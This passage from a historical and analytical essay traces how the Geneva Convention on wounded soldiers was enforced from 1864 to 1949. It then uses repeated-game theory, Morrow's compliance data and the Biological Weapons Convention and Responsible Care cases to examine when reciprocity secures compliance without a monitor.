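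Russia's offer was a conditional commitment, a promise that applies only if the other side does the same. It suited the problem well because each army needed the other's soldiers to recognise its sign, recognition took almost no effort, and both would lose if the arrangement failed. The agreement doesn't show how well the troops then behaved, which the two sides disputed as sharply as France and Germany had. The Institut de Droit International, an association of jurists that Moynier had helped to found, published a manifesto accusing Ottoman forces of violations. The Ottoman Red Crescent Society rejected the charges and insisted that the empire had taken care from the start to make its forces respect the laws of war.

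In this war the Geneva Committee dropped its usual reserve. Forsythe finds that Moynier criticised Ottoman violations at length and the other belligerents much less, though their conduct was also imperfect. Moynier later defended himself by saying that nobody disputed the events. Forsythe sees bias in his criticism and adds that some of the victims were Christians. An unofficial critic that chooses when to speak can damage a government's reputation, but it is a poor substitute for an inspector who applies the same standard to everyone.

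#### Serbia, Japan and Russia

In response to appeals from the Institut, Serbia had published a manual on the laws of war and given it to all its officers by the end of 1880. When Serbia fought Bulgaria in 1885, its officers therefore had less excuse for ignorance than the French had in 1870. The manual is evidence that Serbia prepared its officers, but not of how they treated the Bulgarian wounded.

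Japan's war with China in 1894–95 resembles the Prussian case of 1866. Japan had joined the Convention in 1886, but China did not join until 1904, so the Convention did not bind Japan in this war. Bordwell nevertheless credits the Japanese with generally high standards of conduct. The great exception was Port Arthur, where Japanese troops killed large numbers of Chinese soldiers and civilians after taking the town.

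A mutual treaty obligation can't explain Japan's restraint elsewhere. Reputation is a more likely motive. Moynier and many other Europeans treated membership of the Convention as a sign that a non-Western country was "civilised", and Japan had much to gain from that status. This motive had limits, since the soldiers who did the killing at Port Arthur were not thinking about Japan's standing in Europe.

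Russia and Japan had both joined the Convention long before they went to war in 1904. Good conduct by either army could therefore have come from treaty duty, reciprocity or concern for reputation, and the war provides little evidence of which. China acceded on 29 June 1904, while the two were fighting on Chinese territory, which made it another government that joined when war was close.

### Why armies complied

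The military disadvantage of following each rule explains much of the pattern in 1870–71. Armies usually spared doctors and hospitals, which posed little threat to them. They followed rules less reliably when doing so would have returned soldiers to the enemy, revealed their own positions or taken away their billets. Bordwell adds that most of the Convention's requirements were already recognised usages of war, so some of this restraint might have occurred without a treaty. Moynier himself approvingly quoted the remark that people respected hospitals more because everyone felt they should than because of the Convention.

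Care for enemy wounded fits this pattern less well, because it took beds and surgeons that an army could have kept for its own men. Eyewitnesses told Moynier that senior commanders and relief societies on both sides had generally provided it impartially, though he also collected appalling exceptions. An army's concern for its own wounded helps to explain this. If French doctors could stay with French patients after a retreat, those patients did better and the Germans had fewer men to treat. The Germans therefore gained something from leaving the doctors alone, however the French treated German doctors elsewhere.

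Reciprocity also helps explain compliance. The parole releases and the red crescent are two examples, and *A predisposition to brutality?* describes another, a kind of "live-and-let-live" system in which informal agreements between French and German regular soldiers often kept violence down. The same study suggests that the Germans treated captured irregulars better because the irregulars had treated German prisoners fairly well. These exchanges were local, between men who could see how the other side was behaving. Governments relied on dispatches and newspapers, and reciprocity between them mostly took the form of threats and accusations. Prussia in 1866 and Japan in 1894 also both accepted restraints towards enemies that had not accepted the treaty, so the evidence does not support calling reciprocity *the* reason states complied.

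Poor discipline explains other violations, since a government may sincerely want to comply and still have soldiers who loot hospitals. Moynier found that commanders were seldom accomplices when their men robbed field hospitals. Such violations call for training and punishment more than for pressure on the enemy. The Institut de Droit International argued in its 1880 manual that sensible rules served an army's own interests because they restrained savage instincts and so strengthened discipline.

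German treatment of prisoners supports this explanation. The 1864 Convention did not protect healthy prisoners of war, yet their death rates in German camps were low for the period. In the North German camps 7,230 of 285,124 French prisoners died, or 2.5 per cent, and in Bavaria 3.8 per cent had died by mid-February 1871. During the American Civil War the figure was above 12 per cent on both sides. *A predisposition to brutality?* argues that the German army was not unusually brutal, and its comparison with the Civil War may flatter the Germans. But the Germans also let a French delegation inspect the camps, and it reported favourably. No treaty required them to allow the inspection, but an orderly army with little to hide could do so at little risk.

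Governments showed concern for their reputations in how they answered accusations. When the French complained that shells had hit hospitals in Paris, the Germans denied aiming at them and did not claim a right to do so. Moynier took this as an admission that they had a duty to spare hospitals. But concern for reputation restrains governments only if their audience cares about the victims and hears about them from someone it believes.

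After the battle of Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, British forces, or irregulars fighting alongside them, killed many wounded men of the defeated Mahdist army. Britain had belonged to the Convention since 1865, but the Mahdists had never joined. European witnesses recorded the killings, which caused controversy in Britain. Moynier's bulletin reprinted much the same account that the British government had given Parliament, in which the enemy had committed atrocities and attacked anyone who tried to help its wounded. Forsythe considers that account dubious. Sparing the wounded would have put the victors at little disadvantage, but they faced no enemy able to retaliate, and Moynier was unwilling to hold them to the standard he had applied to the Ottomans.

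## From reciprocity to inquiry and punishment, 1872–1949

In January 1872, less than a year after France and Germany made peace, Moynier proposed an international court to try violations of the Geneva Convention. He had long opposed giving an international body such power. Legal Anthology's *Note sur la creation d’une institution judiciaire internationale* explains that the war changed his mind, because some of those who should have condemned atrocities had inflamed feeling instead. Governments had also done little before the war to pass the penal laws he was counting on, and during it they showed little zeal for punishing their own men.

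In the note in which he judged a "purely moral" sanction insufficient, Moynier regretted that the Convention's drafters, himself included, had left punishment entirely to the states. He still supported the treaty, but after one major war he no longer believed that honour and publicity alone could secure compliance.

He was partly answering Gustave Rolin-Jaequemyns, a Belgian jurist who had called for better training of soldiers and, if a tribunal was too much to ask, a permanent international commission of inquiry. Rolin-Jaequemyns worried that military courts would be too lenient with their own side, according to Segesser's *National and International Means of (Military) Justice* (2025).

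### Moynier's tribunal

Moynier had a model in an arbitration then under way in Geneva. Britain and the United States had agreed in May 1871 to let five arbitrators decide American claims over the *Alabama*, a British-built warship that had raided Union shipping for the Confederacy.

His own tribunal would also have five members. When war broke out between parties to the Convention, the president of Switzerland would choose three neutral member states by lot. These three states and the two belligerents would each appoint one adjudicator. The five adjudicators would decide where to sit and how to proceed, but they would have to let both sides contest the facts. Rosenne points out in *Antecedents of the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court Revisited* that only the procedure for setting up a court would be permanent, not the court itself.

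The tribunal could open a case only after a complaint from an interested government, but the accused side could not then refuse its jurisdiction. It would find each accused person guilty or not guilty and choose a penalty under rules that a second treaty would lay down. If the complaint asked for compensation, the tribunal could set the amount, and the offender's government would have to pay. Moynier wanted governments to be liable so that they would have a direct financial interest in compliance.

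The tribunal would send its judgments to the governments concerned, which would have to carry out the penalties themselves. It would also send the judgments to every other member state for publication. The belligerents would pay the costs.

The draft called for a verdict on each accused person and made the state liable for compensation. Neureiter, a journalist who wrote her dissertation on the proposal, describes it as a court for punishing states and not individuals, but the draft doesn't support this.

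The plan would have filled the main gap the war had exposed, that nobody could settle an accusation. Under Moynier's draft, France could have filed a complaint about the ammunition it said the Prussians were moving under the red cross, and a panel with a neutral majority would have heard both governments. But the plan still depended on the belligerents to file complaints and carry out sentences. If neither government complained, perhaps because each had something to hide, the tribunal would have had nothing to hear. If it convicted a soldier who was safely at home, only his own government could have punished him.

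### The replies to Moynier

Francis Lieber, who had written the American code of 1863, replied to General Dufour in April 1872 that the court was neither desirable nor reasonable. John Westlake, an English international lawyer, was also sceptical, and both men preferred to leave punishment to national courts. Some other critics objected that no international police force existed to carry out the court's judgments, while others favoured ordinary arbitration between the two states in dispute.

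Accounts differ on the Prussian government's position. Neureiter cites British newspaper reports that Prussia alone promised its "hearty support". Segesser, using the Geneva Committee's minutes for March 1872, finds that the Prussian and Swiss responses were rather negative. The minutes are the better evidence because the Committee received the replies.

Prussia was cool toward Moynier's court, though it had no general dislike of international trials. Brockman-Hawe's *Punishing Warmongers for Their “Mad and Criminal Projects”* recounts that Bismarck himself had sought to have the French “intellectual originators and instigators” of the war tried before an international criminal court. A trial of the defeated enemy's leaders would have posed little danger to Prussia, whereas Moynier's court could have convicted Prussian soldiers.

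Moynier's proposal had supporters. The Italian government tended to approve, and the relief society in Madrid sent a reply, apparently the only national society to do so. The French jurist Achille Morin, the German jurist Franz von Holtzendorff and Rolin-Jaequemyns all thought the idea clear and logical, and a great step forward for international law, but they doubted that states would accept such a limit on their sovereignty.

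Rosenne also identifies practical obstacles. No permanent international court existed, and no agreed code listed the acts for which a soldier could be prosecuted. Few states would hand over their own nationals. Moynier came to share these doubts, writing in his personal notes that the obstacles in international law "seem too difficult to overcome".

The Geneva Committee also had a more urgent problem, because after 1870 jurists, journalists and senior officers attacked the Convention so fundamentally that its survival was in doubt. It concentrated on defending the existing text, and succeeded. It had reason to be cautious, since pressing reluctant governments to accept a court might have given them another reason to abandon the treaty.

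### The resolution of 1895

For the next two decades the discussion moved towards national law. At a conference on the laws of war in Brussels in 1874, the French general Eugène Arnaudeau called for states to standardise their penal laws. Joseph Hornung, a jurist from Geneva, took this up in a report to the Institut de Droit International in 1879. He argued that it was better for a state to impose obligations on its own side than to have to act on someone else's complaint. The Institut followed him in its 1880 manual, which made offenders liable to punishment under penal law, after a hearing, by whichever belligerent held them.

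Moynier tried again in 1893 with a more modest plan. An international commission would investigate alleged violations, but national courts would still judge and punish them, ideally with similar penalties everywhere. Several leading international lawyers, including Fedor Martens of Russia and Thomas Holland of Britain, opposed even this as an intrusion on sovereignty.

The Institut adopted a weaker version at Cambridge on 12 August 1895, with Moynier as one of its two rapporteurs. Its text, *La sanction pénale à donner à la Convention de Genève*, is a draft agreement for governments to sign. Each state would write a penal law covering every possible violation of the Convention, bring it into force within three years, and notify the Swiss government, which would inform the other members. States would also have to report any later changes to their laws.

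Under the draft, a belligerent that believed the enemy had violated the Convention could also request an inquiry through a neutral state. The accused state would have to conduct the inquiry through its own authorities, report the result to the neutral state and punish anyone found guilty.

This duty required the accused government to investigate itself and respond. It did not amount to verification, because that government controlled the evidence and chose the investigators. The neutral state passed on messages and could not reject a poor report. Still, a government that had to put its findings in writing would have found it harder to ignore a charge or simply deny it.

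The Institut also expressed a wish that states recognise an international Red Cross committee, whose members could join an inquiry in the war zone. They could join only at the accused state's request and would work under its authorities. The Institut presented this as a benefit to the accused, who could use it to prove its impartiality and its soldiers' innocence. That might well have appealed to an honest government, but a dishonest one could keep the members out by not asking for them.

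In 1872 Moynier wanted a court with a neutral majority, but by 1895 he was sponsoring an inquiry run by the accused. He scaled back his proposals each time to find something governments would sign. The Institut was a private association, so its resolution bound no state. The rules on land warfare that governments agreed at The Hague in 1899 did not address punishment. In his last major publication, in 1898, Moynier conceded that punishment remained mainly a national matter and that diplomacy could only urge states to act.

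### What the revision of 1906 adopted

The *Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded and Sick* (1906) took up the idea of penal legislation but made it less demanding. The Institut had wanted laws against all possible violations, but Article 28 covered only robbery and ill-treatment of the wounded and misuse of the red cross in wartime, and only where existing military law was insufficient. Governments had five years from ratification, instead of three, to tell one another through Switzerland what measures they had taken.

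Other articles dealt with problems from the war of 1870–71. Article 26 required governments to teach the rules to their troops. Both armies had improvised stamped armbands and identity papers, and Article 20 made these permanent, though only medical staff without a uniform needed the papers. Article 21 allowed the flag to fly only over medical units and establishments that the treaty protected, and only with military consent. The stamps and papers let a soldier check whether a man with an armband was entitled to it, but nobody could yet check how the soldier's army behaved.

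The 1906 text contains no tribunal or commission of inquiry, or even the Institut's procedure for asking the enemy to investigate itself. The conference adopted a wish that states take disagreements about the treaty's meaning to the Permanent Court at The Hague, an arbitration body founded in 1899. The wish covered only disputes that arose in peacetime, and only "if permitted by the cases and circumstances". Thirty-three states supported it, including Spain provisionally. Britain, Japan and Korea rejected it.

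The general participation clause in Article 24 made the revision weaker than the original in one respect. The clause would rarely have mattered in a war between two states, but in a war between large alliances, one small belligerent that had not ratified the convention could release all the great powers from it. Lawyers were still arguing about the clause when the First World War ended. *The ICRC in the First World War* (2016) cites a December 1918 letter from the American legation in Berne explaining a position based on Article 24 to the ICRC. The following month, the ICRC's journal published a study of whether the Geneva and Hague conventions had applied at all.

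### Reprisals in the First World War

Without an accepted way to settle complaints, governments enforced the rules by retaliating. This weakened the Convention's central promise, as the treatment of captured doctors and orderlies shows. Under Article 12 of the 1906 text, captured medical staff could no longer choose when to rejoin their own army. The captor could keep them until their help was "no longer indispensable", and the article did not specify who would decide this.

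In autumn 1914 France accused Germany of holding French medical staff unlawfully. As the ICRC recounts in its history of wartime reprisals, Germany replied that it had captured far more soldiers than France had and needed the French doctors to treat them. It added that it was retaliating against Russia and Britain for detaining German staff. The ICRC circulated its interpretation of the treaty that December. Germany disagreed with it. France agreed but kept its German prisoners because Germany had broken the rule first.

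Some of the staff went home in spring 1915, but the exchanges then stalled again. In May 1916 the two governments agreed to send captured medical staff to Switzerland, but each then held some back in retaliation. In June Germany made the release of French, Belgian and British staff depend on Russia's conduct, so a French doctor's freedom could depend on Russian actions that neither he nor his government could control. Regular repatriation resumed only in the summer of 1917.

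Prisoners of war suffered more directly from reprisals. In 1916, after France sent German prisoners to labour camps in North Africa, Germany sent French prisoners to camps in the Baltic region, and France backed down. That May France decided to use German prisoners to support the French army at the front, which clearly violated the Hague rules. In spring 1917 Germany announced that it would send all newly captured French and British soldiers to the front lines. France and Britain then agreed to move their German prisoners at least 30 kilometres back from the front.

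The 1917 agreement is the strongest evidence from the war that reprisals could restore compliance. The demand was specific, each side could find out whether the other had met it, and both wanted their own men out of range. But prisoners on both sides had spent months under fire or in harsh camps before the agreement, and the ICRC notes that reprisals against prisoners continued afterwards. The ICRC also suggests that fear of reprisals probably prevented some ill-treatment, which is plausible but hard to measure because the evidence would consist of things that governments decided not to do.

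The evidence on hospital ships is similarly unclear. After Germany announced in January 1917 that it would sink them in the Channel and the North Sea, France put German prisoners on board its own. France lost none, while Britain lost several. But the Allies had also decided to remove the distinctive markings from their hospital ships and sail them without lights, so the prisoners may not be why the French ships survived.

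Retaliation also gave governments an excuse for doing what they wanted. Germany was the first to use poison gas on a large scale, in spring 1915, and each side then justified its own use as a response to the other's breach. Retaliating with gas did not make the enemy return to the rule, and by 1917 the armies were using mustard gas.

ICRC delegates visited prison camps, and their favourable reports on British camps made it hard for Germany to justify reprisals against British prisoners. These visits provided a limited form of verification, but the belligerents found ways to obstruct it. France scattered its camps around the country, which made them harder for neutral countries to assess, and prisoners were often afraid to speak honestly to visitors.

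The ICRC had no such access when charges concerned the battlefield. It passed accusations from one side to the other and published them, as it had in 1870. In 1916 an official of the Austrian Red Cross suggested taking one dispute to an arbitral tribunal, but the idea was rejected. In July 1916 the ICRC appealed to all the belligerents to stop reprisals against prisoners. The French Red Cross complained that the appeal should have been directed only at Germany.

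### The conventions of 1929 and 1949

Governments met in Geneva in July 1929 and adopted two treaties. One replaced the 1906 text on the wounded and sick, and the other was the first full treaty on prisoners of war. Their articles divide several reforms between them: the end of the participation clause, a ban on reprisals, inquiries, and neutral inspection. The wounded and the prisoners therefore received different protection, though summaries often credit the reforms to "the 1929 conventions" together.

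| Treaty | If a belligerent is outside the treaty | Reprisals against protected people | Who examines compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1864 | No provision | No provision | Nobody |
| 1906 | The treaty stops binding all belligerents (Art. 24) | No provision | Nobody |
| 1929, wounded and sick | Members stay bound to one another (Art. 25) | No provision | An inquiry, if a belligerent requests it (Art. 30) |
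| 1929, prisoners of war | Members stay bound to one another (Art. 82) | Forbidden (Art. 2) | Protecting powers, which may visit camps (Art. 86) |
| 1949, First Convention | Members stay bound to one another, and to an outsider that accepts and applies the treaty (Art. 2) | Forbidden (Art. 46) | Protecting powers (Art. 8) and an inquiry on request (Art. 52) |

A protecting power is a neutral state that looks after one belligerent's interests in the territory of the other. The prisoner-of-war convention allowed its representatives to enter every place where prisoners were held and, as a general rule, to talk to them without witnesses. Private conversations addressed the fear that had silenced prisoners in the First World War. The detaining state still had to approve each delegate.

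The convention on the wounded, the direct successor to the 1864 treaty, got an inquiry procedure instead. The procedure was stronger than the Institut's 1895 plan, which gave the accused state sole charge of the investigation, but weaker than Moynier's tribunal, because the belligerents had to agree on how to conduct the inquiry. A government with something to hide could block an inquiry by not agreeing. The 1949 text recommended that parties who could not agree on a procedure choose an umpire to settle it, but they had to agree on the umpire too.

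Both 1929 conventions already required states to respect them "in all circumstances". Article 1 of each 1949 convention added a duty to "ensure respect", and the First Convention extended the ban on reprisals to the wounded, medical staff, and their buildings and equipment. From then on, a state could not lawfully shell a hospital in retaliation for the shelling of one of its own. The founders of the Red Cross may have wanted this from the start, as Peeler argues, but the conventions did not provide it for 85 years.

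The 1949 conventions kept some reciprocity. Under Article 2, members must also apply the treaty to an outside power if that power "accepts and applies" it. An outsider can gain the treaty's protection through its conduct, without acceding. The wording is close to Davis's phrase about implied consent. The 1864 convention had no equivalent, so the idea of consent through conduct fits it less well than the 1949 conventions, though the idea is sometimes used to describe it.

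The last major change concerned punishment. The 1949 conventions defined certain "grave breaches", such as wilful killing and torture of protected people. Article 49 of the First Convention requires every member to search for people accused of these breaches and either try them, whatever their nationality, or hand them over to another member for trial. This kept trials in national courts, as Lieber and Hornung had preferred, but no longer left them only to the offender's own government. The ICRC had suggested letting an international court hear such cases too. As Rosenne notes, states did not pursue this, and did not agree to a permanent international criminal court until 1998.

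The treaty that now covers the subjects of the original ten articles has 64 articles and two annexes, according to the ICRC's *Convention (I) for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded* (1949).

### Two readings of the 1864 design

One reading of this history is that a treaty without a monitor failed and states had to replace it. Moynier's change of mind supports this, since he had the strongest reasons to defend the original design. So do the later revisions, in which states eventually added penal laws, then inquiries and neutral inspection, and forbade the retaliation that had served as a substitute. The weakness persisted wherever nobody had the power to investigate. *The ICRC in the First World War* refers to records of a 1948 conference that show the organisation's despair over how rarely anyone had investigated the complaints it passed on.

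On the other reading, the 1864 Convention was a workable first step. Its central rule, that armies must care for the wounded of either side, survived every revision. Governments that refused Moynier's court in 1872 would probably have refused it in 1864 too, and a treaty with a court might have attracted very few members. Moynier called it a "happy coincidence" that humanity matched the belligerents' recognised interests. The simple text brought most governments into one agreement, and they learned from its failures in 1870 which controls they needed.

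A stricter treaty may have been possible at the time. From 1819 to 1871, Britain had treaties with other states that allowed the Royal Navy to stop ships suspected of slave trading. Mixed commissions ruled on the ships without appeal. By Rosenne's estimate, they condemned more than 600 vessels and freed about 80,000 people, while the crews went home to face their own courts. So some nineteenth-century governments accepted outside inspection and binding decisions, though probably largely because of British naval power. The 1864 drafters did not propose anything similar for armies, so they never found out whether armies would accept it.

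The evidence favours the second reading for the Convention's rules about the wounded and the first for its enforcement. States kept the duties but replaced the way they were enforced. The first step did not lead automatically to the next. Moynier identified what was missing within eight years, but states took another 57 to adopt even a voluntary inquiry, and did so only after a world war in which they had held one another's doctors hostage.

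## When reciprocity works without a monitor

Retaliation in the First World War led governments to move prisoners back from the front, but it did not stop the use of gas. The theory of repeated games helps explain why a threat to retaliate works in some cases and fails in others. In a repeated game, the same parties face the same choice many times and can react to what the others did before.

Robert Axelrod, an American political scientist, made the idea famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He had invited experts to submit computer programs that would play a simple game against one another repeatedly. The most successful program, "tit for tat", cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in international relations*, took up the same problem for governments. Governments have no common authority to enforce cooperation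 between them, so whatever produces it has to be compatible with sovereignty and self-help.

The game in Axelrod's tournament was the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, which here means keeping a rule or breaking it. In Axelrod (2000), a player does best by defecting alone, next best if both cooperate, worse if both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. In a single round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. If the game is repeated and the players don't know when it will end, each has a reason to cooperate now to keep the other cooperating later.

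A party that is thinking of breaking a rule will weigh what it gains today against what it may lose afterwards. For reciprocity alone to hold it back, four conditions have to be met:

1. The other party notices the breach.
2. The other party can answer it.
3. The answer hurts the party that broke the rule.
4. The two parties expect to meet again.

If any one of these conditions fails completely, a breach brings no future loss and the violator gains from it. The British at Omdurman, for example, faced an enemy that could see them killing its wounded but could not retaliate. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) stresses the need to notice a breach, which it describes as "the ability to distinguish between cooperation and defection by others".

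### A worked example

Suppose two parties have promised to keep a rule. In each round, each receives 3 if both comply and 1 if both breach. If only one breaches, it receives 5 and the other receives 0. A party that detects a breach stops complying for good, and from then on each receives 1 per round. Assume for now that neither makes a false accusation, and that the victim can't infer a breach from its own losses.

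Let d be the weight a party gives to the next round compared with this one. If d is 0.9, a payoff next round is worth nine-tenths of the same payoff now. A party has a low d if it is impatient or expects the relationship to end soon. Let q be the chance that the other side detects a breach in the round when it happens.

A party that breaches once gains 2 immediately, because it receives 5 instead of 3. If the other side detects the breach, the cheat loses 2 in every later round, because it receives 1 instead of 3. The later rounds have weights of d, d², d³ and so on, which add up to d/(1 − d). The expected loss is therefore 2qd/(1 − d), and compliance pays when this is at least as large as the gain:

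2 ≤ 2qd/(1 − d)

1 − d ≤ qd

d ≥ 1/(1 + q)

A party might instead breach in every round until the other side notices. Its expected total, V, satisfies V = 5 + d[q/(1 − d) + (1 − q)V], while a party that always complies expects 3/(1 − d). Solving for V and comparing the two gives the same threshold.

The last column of the table is for a party that values all rounds equally, so d is just the chance of another round. The column gives the average number of rounds, including the current one, that such a party must expect for compliance to be in its interest, which is 1 + 1/q.

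| Chance of detecting a breach (q) | Lowest d at which compliance pays | Expected number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.1 | about 0.91 | 11 |
| 0 | no value below 1 | no finite number |

Patience can make up for poor detection, but only to a point. A party that values the next round at 0.8 times the current one will comply if the other side catches one breach in four, but will cheat if the other side catches only one in ten. If the other side never detects breaches, even an extremely patient party does better by cheating.

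The other conditions also affect the calculation. If the victim can retaliate against only half of the breaches it detects, the effective value of q is halved. If the payoff from mutual breach is 2.5 instead of 1, retaliation does little harm, and the threshold with perfect detection rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If both parties know which round is the last, neither has a reason to comply in it, which removes the reason to comply in the round before, and so on back to the first.

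Meeting the threshold doesn't guarantee compliance. If each party expects the other to breach, breaching is the better choice at any d and q. Each party therefore also needs reason to believe that the other intends to keep the agreement.

### False accusations

The example assumed that accusations are always true, which was far from true in 1870. Let f be the chance that a mistaken accusation ends cooperation in a round where both parties complied. Such mistakes make compliance less attractive. Cooperation is worth less, because it may collapse even when both parties comply. Breaching also raises the chance of collapse by less, from f to q instead of from zero to q.

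If mistakes can occur, the future value of cooperation over permanent breach falls from 2/(1 − d) to 2/(1 − d + df). A party that breaches gains 2 now but raises its chance of losing that value from the next round on by q − f. Compliance is therefore at least as good as breach when 1 − d + df ≤ d(q − f), which simplifies to d ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2f).

Suppose q, the chance of catching a real breach, is 0.25. If cooperation collapses by mistake in one round out of twenty (f = 0.05), the threshold for d rises from 0.8 to about 0.87. Once f reaches 0.125, half of q, no value of d below 1 is enough. So a party that is often punished for breaches it did not commit has little reason to comply.

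Both sides can keep a mistake from ending cooperation for good by retaliating for a few rounds and then forgiving, but such a short punishment doesn't deter cheating when detection is poor. With q at 0.25, the expected penalty for a breach is only a quarter of the full punishment, so even a very patient party will cheat unless the retaliation lasts at least five rounds. At exactly five rounds, d still has to be at least about 0.93. Better evidence helps because it catches more real breaches and clears more innocent parties.

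Tit for tat is more forgiving, but if one side mistakes an accident for a breach and retaliates, the other retaliates in turn, and the exchange can continue indefinitely. Moynier described a similar cycle of mistakes and reprisals in the Franco-German war.

### Morrow's study of the laws of war

In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, tested the role of reciprocity. He argued that a public treaty lets each side know what to expect from the other, and that the threat of retaliation then gives both a reason to keep it. *Compliance with the Laws of War* (Morrow and Jo, 2006) describes the data. The figures below come from *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009), a draft of his later book that uses the same data and gives fuller results.

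The data cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case is one side's conduct towards one enemy on one issue, such as France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. The nine issues include prisoners, civilians, chemical and biological weapons, and the wounded. Morrow's team searched histories and press reports and scored how serious and frequent each side's violations were. He then grouped the scores into four levels. Of the 947 cases with evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high compliance, 21 per cent low compliance and 6 per cent noncompliance.

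Reciprocity is hard to estimate from such data because each side's conduct influences the other's, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect. Morrow therefore used instrumental variables, replacing the enemy's actual compliance with a prediction based on other factors. He also gave more weight to the better-documented cases. For some issues where he had no information about one side, he assumed a standard level of conduct, reasoning that even disciplined armies commit some violations. He reports that the main patterns held when he left these cases out.

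In over 90 per cent of cases, the two sides' conduct on the same issue was no more than one level apart. Morrow estimates that reciprocal responses were 28 to 162 per cent stronger when both sides had ratified the most recent treaty than in other cases. Full compliance was also slightly more likely. Ratification hardly seems to matter in the raw figures, and its effect appears only after Morrow controls for the issue and the enemy's conduct.

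Joint ratification therefore gave each state more reason to hold back, but it also made retaliation stronger once one of them broke the rules. Reciprocity was weakest, and the pair's combined compliance record was poorest, when only one of the two had ratified the treaty.

Democracies that had ratified a treaty also complied more than democracies that had not, while for other states ratification made little difference beyond the effect of joint ratification. Democracies that had not ratified had the worst record of all, partly because of aerial bombing, which democracies carried out on a large scale and which no treaty in force has ever specifically regulated.

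#### Differences between issues

The issue affected compliance at least as much as reciprocity did. In Morrow's ranking, which excludes declarations of war, chemical and biological weapons had the best record, followed by armistices, conduct at sea, aerial bombing, cultural property, the wounded, prisoners of war and, last, civilians. Expected compliance is about one level lower for civilians than for chemical weapons. When both sides have ratified, it falls by about the same amount if the enemy goes from full compliance to noncompliance.

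Morrow explains the ranking by how easily individual soldiers can break each rule. A soldier can't use chemical weapons unless his commanders supply them, so their use is almost certainly policy. But any armed soldier can kill a prisoner or a wounded man against orders, and the enemy then has to guess whether the soldier's government approved. On the four issues where soldiers had the least scope to break the rules on their own, both sides complied fully in 57 per cent of cases when both had ratified, compared with 37 per cent when neither had.

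Protection of the wounded, the subject of the 1864 Convention, ranks only sixth out of eight for compliance in Morrow's data. The ranking is relative, so it doesn't show that armies usually mistreated the wounded. Morrow also judged conduct by the most recent treaties, which ask for more than the original ten articles, and his data begin 36 years after the Convention. Still, the low ranking is evidence against the idea that protecting the wounded is an easy rule to keep once fighting has begun.

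Morrow also searched the same data for cases where one side behaved well while the other often committed major violations. In many of them, the restrained side had little ability to retaliate. In all the rest, one side had chosen to treat the enemy's wounded humanely despite how its own were being treated. There were only seven such cases, but they fit the evidence from Prussia in 1866 that care for the wounded can survive without reciprocity.

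#### How far the results go

Retaliation, where it happened, seems to have been quick. Morrow estimates that after one side's first violation, there was almost a five-in-six chance that the other would commit one within five days. He doesn't claim that all of these were reprisals, since both armies could easily commit violations in the opening battles of a war without either responding to the other. The data summarise each side's conduct over a whole war, so they can't show who responded to whom after each side's first violation.

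Retaliation also seems to have stayed mostly within the issue on which the violation occurred. Morrow found little sign, for example, that armies answered the mistreatment of prisoners by attacking civilians. If this is right, one rule can fail without causing the others to fail, but a party that can't respond on the same issue may have no response it is willing to use.

Chilton reviewed the finished book, *Order within Anarchy* (2014), in *Gaming the Laws of War*. He admired its approach but found the tests hard to follow, because the questions in the statistical chapters don't quite match the hypotheses they are supposed to test. He also questioned how far the results apply to later conflicts. Most wars are now civil wars, which the data exclude. Almost every state has joined the 1949 conventions, so ratification is no longer much evidence of what a particular government intends.

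Chilton thinks that German prisoner camps in the Second World War best illustrate Morrow's argument. About 4 per cent of prisoners from the Western powers died in them, compared with 57 per cent of Soviet prisoners. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the prisoner-of-war treaty, while the Soviet Union had not. The contrast fits the theory, but the Nazi government also regarded Soviet prisoners as racially inferior, which could explain much of the gap regardless of the treaty.

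Governments choose which treaties to ratify, and they may join those they already intend to keep. Ratification would then be correlated with good conduct without causing it. Simmons warns in *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (2009) that nearly all studies of treaty effects face serious selection problems of this kind. The problem especially affects Morrow's finding about democracies. Selection less easily explains why two states retaliate more strongly against each other when both have ratified a treaty.

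Pressure to comply may also come from countries outside the war. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a study of attacks on civilians, argues that states obey the law when they think third countries are likely enough to coerce them. A victim that can't retaliate may therefore still have some protection. Chilton points out that reciprocity poorly explains treaties that protect a public good, such as a stable climate. Each breach harms everyone a little, and withdrawing in response would harm the innocent parties along with the guilty one.

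### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and production of biological weapons. Instead of inspections, members rely on one another's commitments, on information that governments volunteer, and on consultation if they suspect a violation. *Governing dual-use technologies* recounts that the Soviet Union joined but secretly kept a weapons programme, which defectors eventually exposed.

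In the worked example's terms, q was close to zero for years. Other members could not respond to a breach they didn't know about, so the Soviet government could benefit from their restraint without giving up its own programme. Even if they had known, responding would have been awkward. The treaty lets a member complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The United States had already given up its own offensive programme and had no wish to restart it.

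The case shows that a state can break an uninspected treaty for a long time, but not that inspectors would have caught it. The International Atomic Energy Agency had the power to inspect nuclear sites, yet an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The agency then investigated, found that Iran had violated its obligations and reported it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Inspectors may be as useful for settling accusations as for discovering violations.

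The biological treaty has no such body partly because the United States rejected a proposed verification method over concerns about proprietary information. Companies that would have to admit inspectors can be an obstacle even when a treaty is between states.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry offers a test with companies instead of governments. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, created a programme called Responsible Care. The industry's reputation had collapsed after several accidents, especially the one at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. Most of the public didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered when others were careless.

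Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which contained ten principles and more than a hundred management practices. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent in a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The programme did not require outside verification, and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

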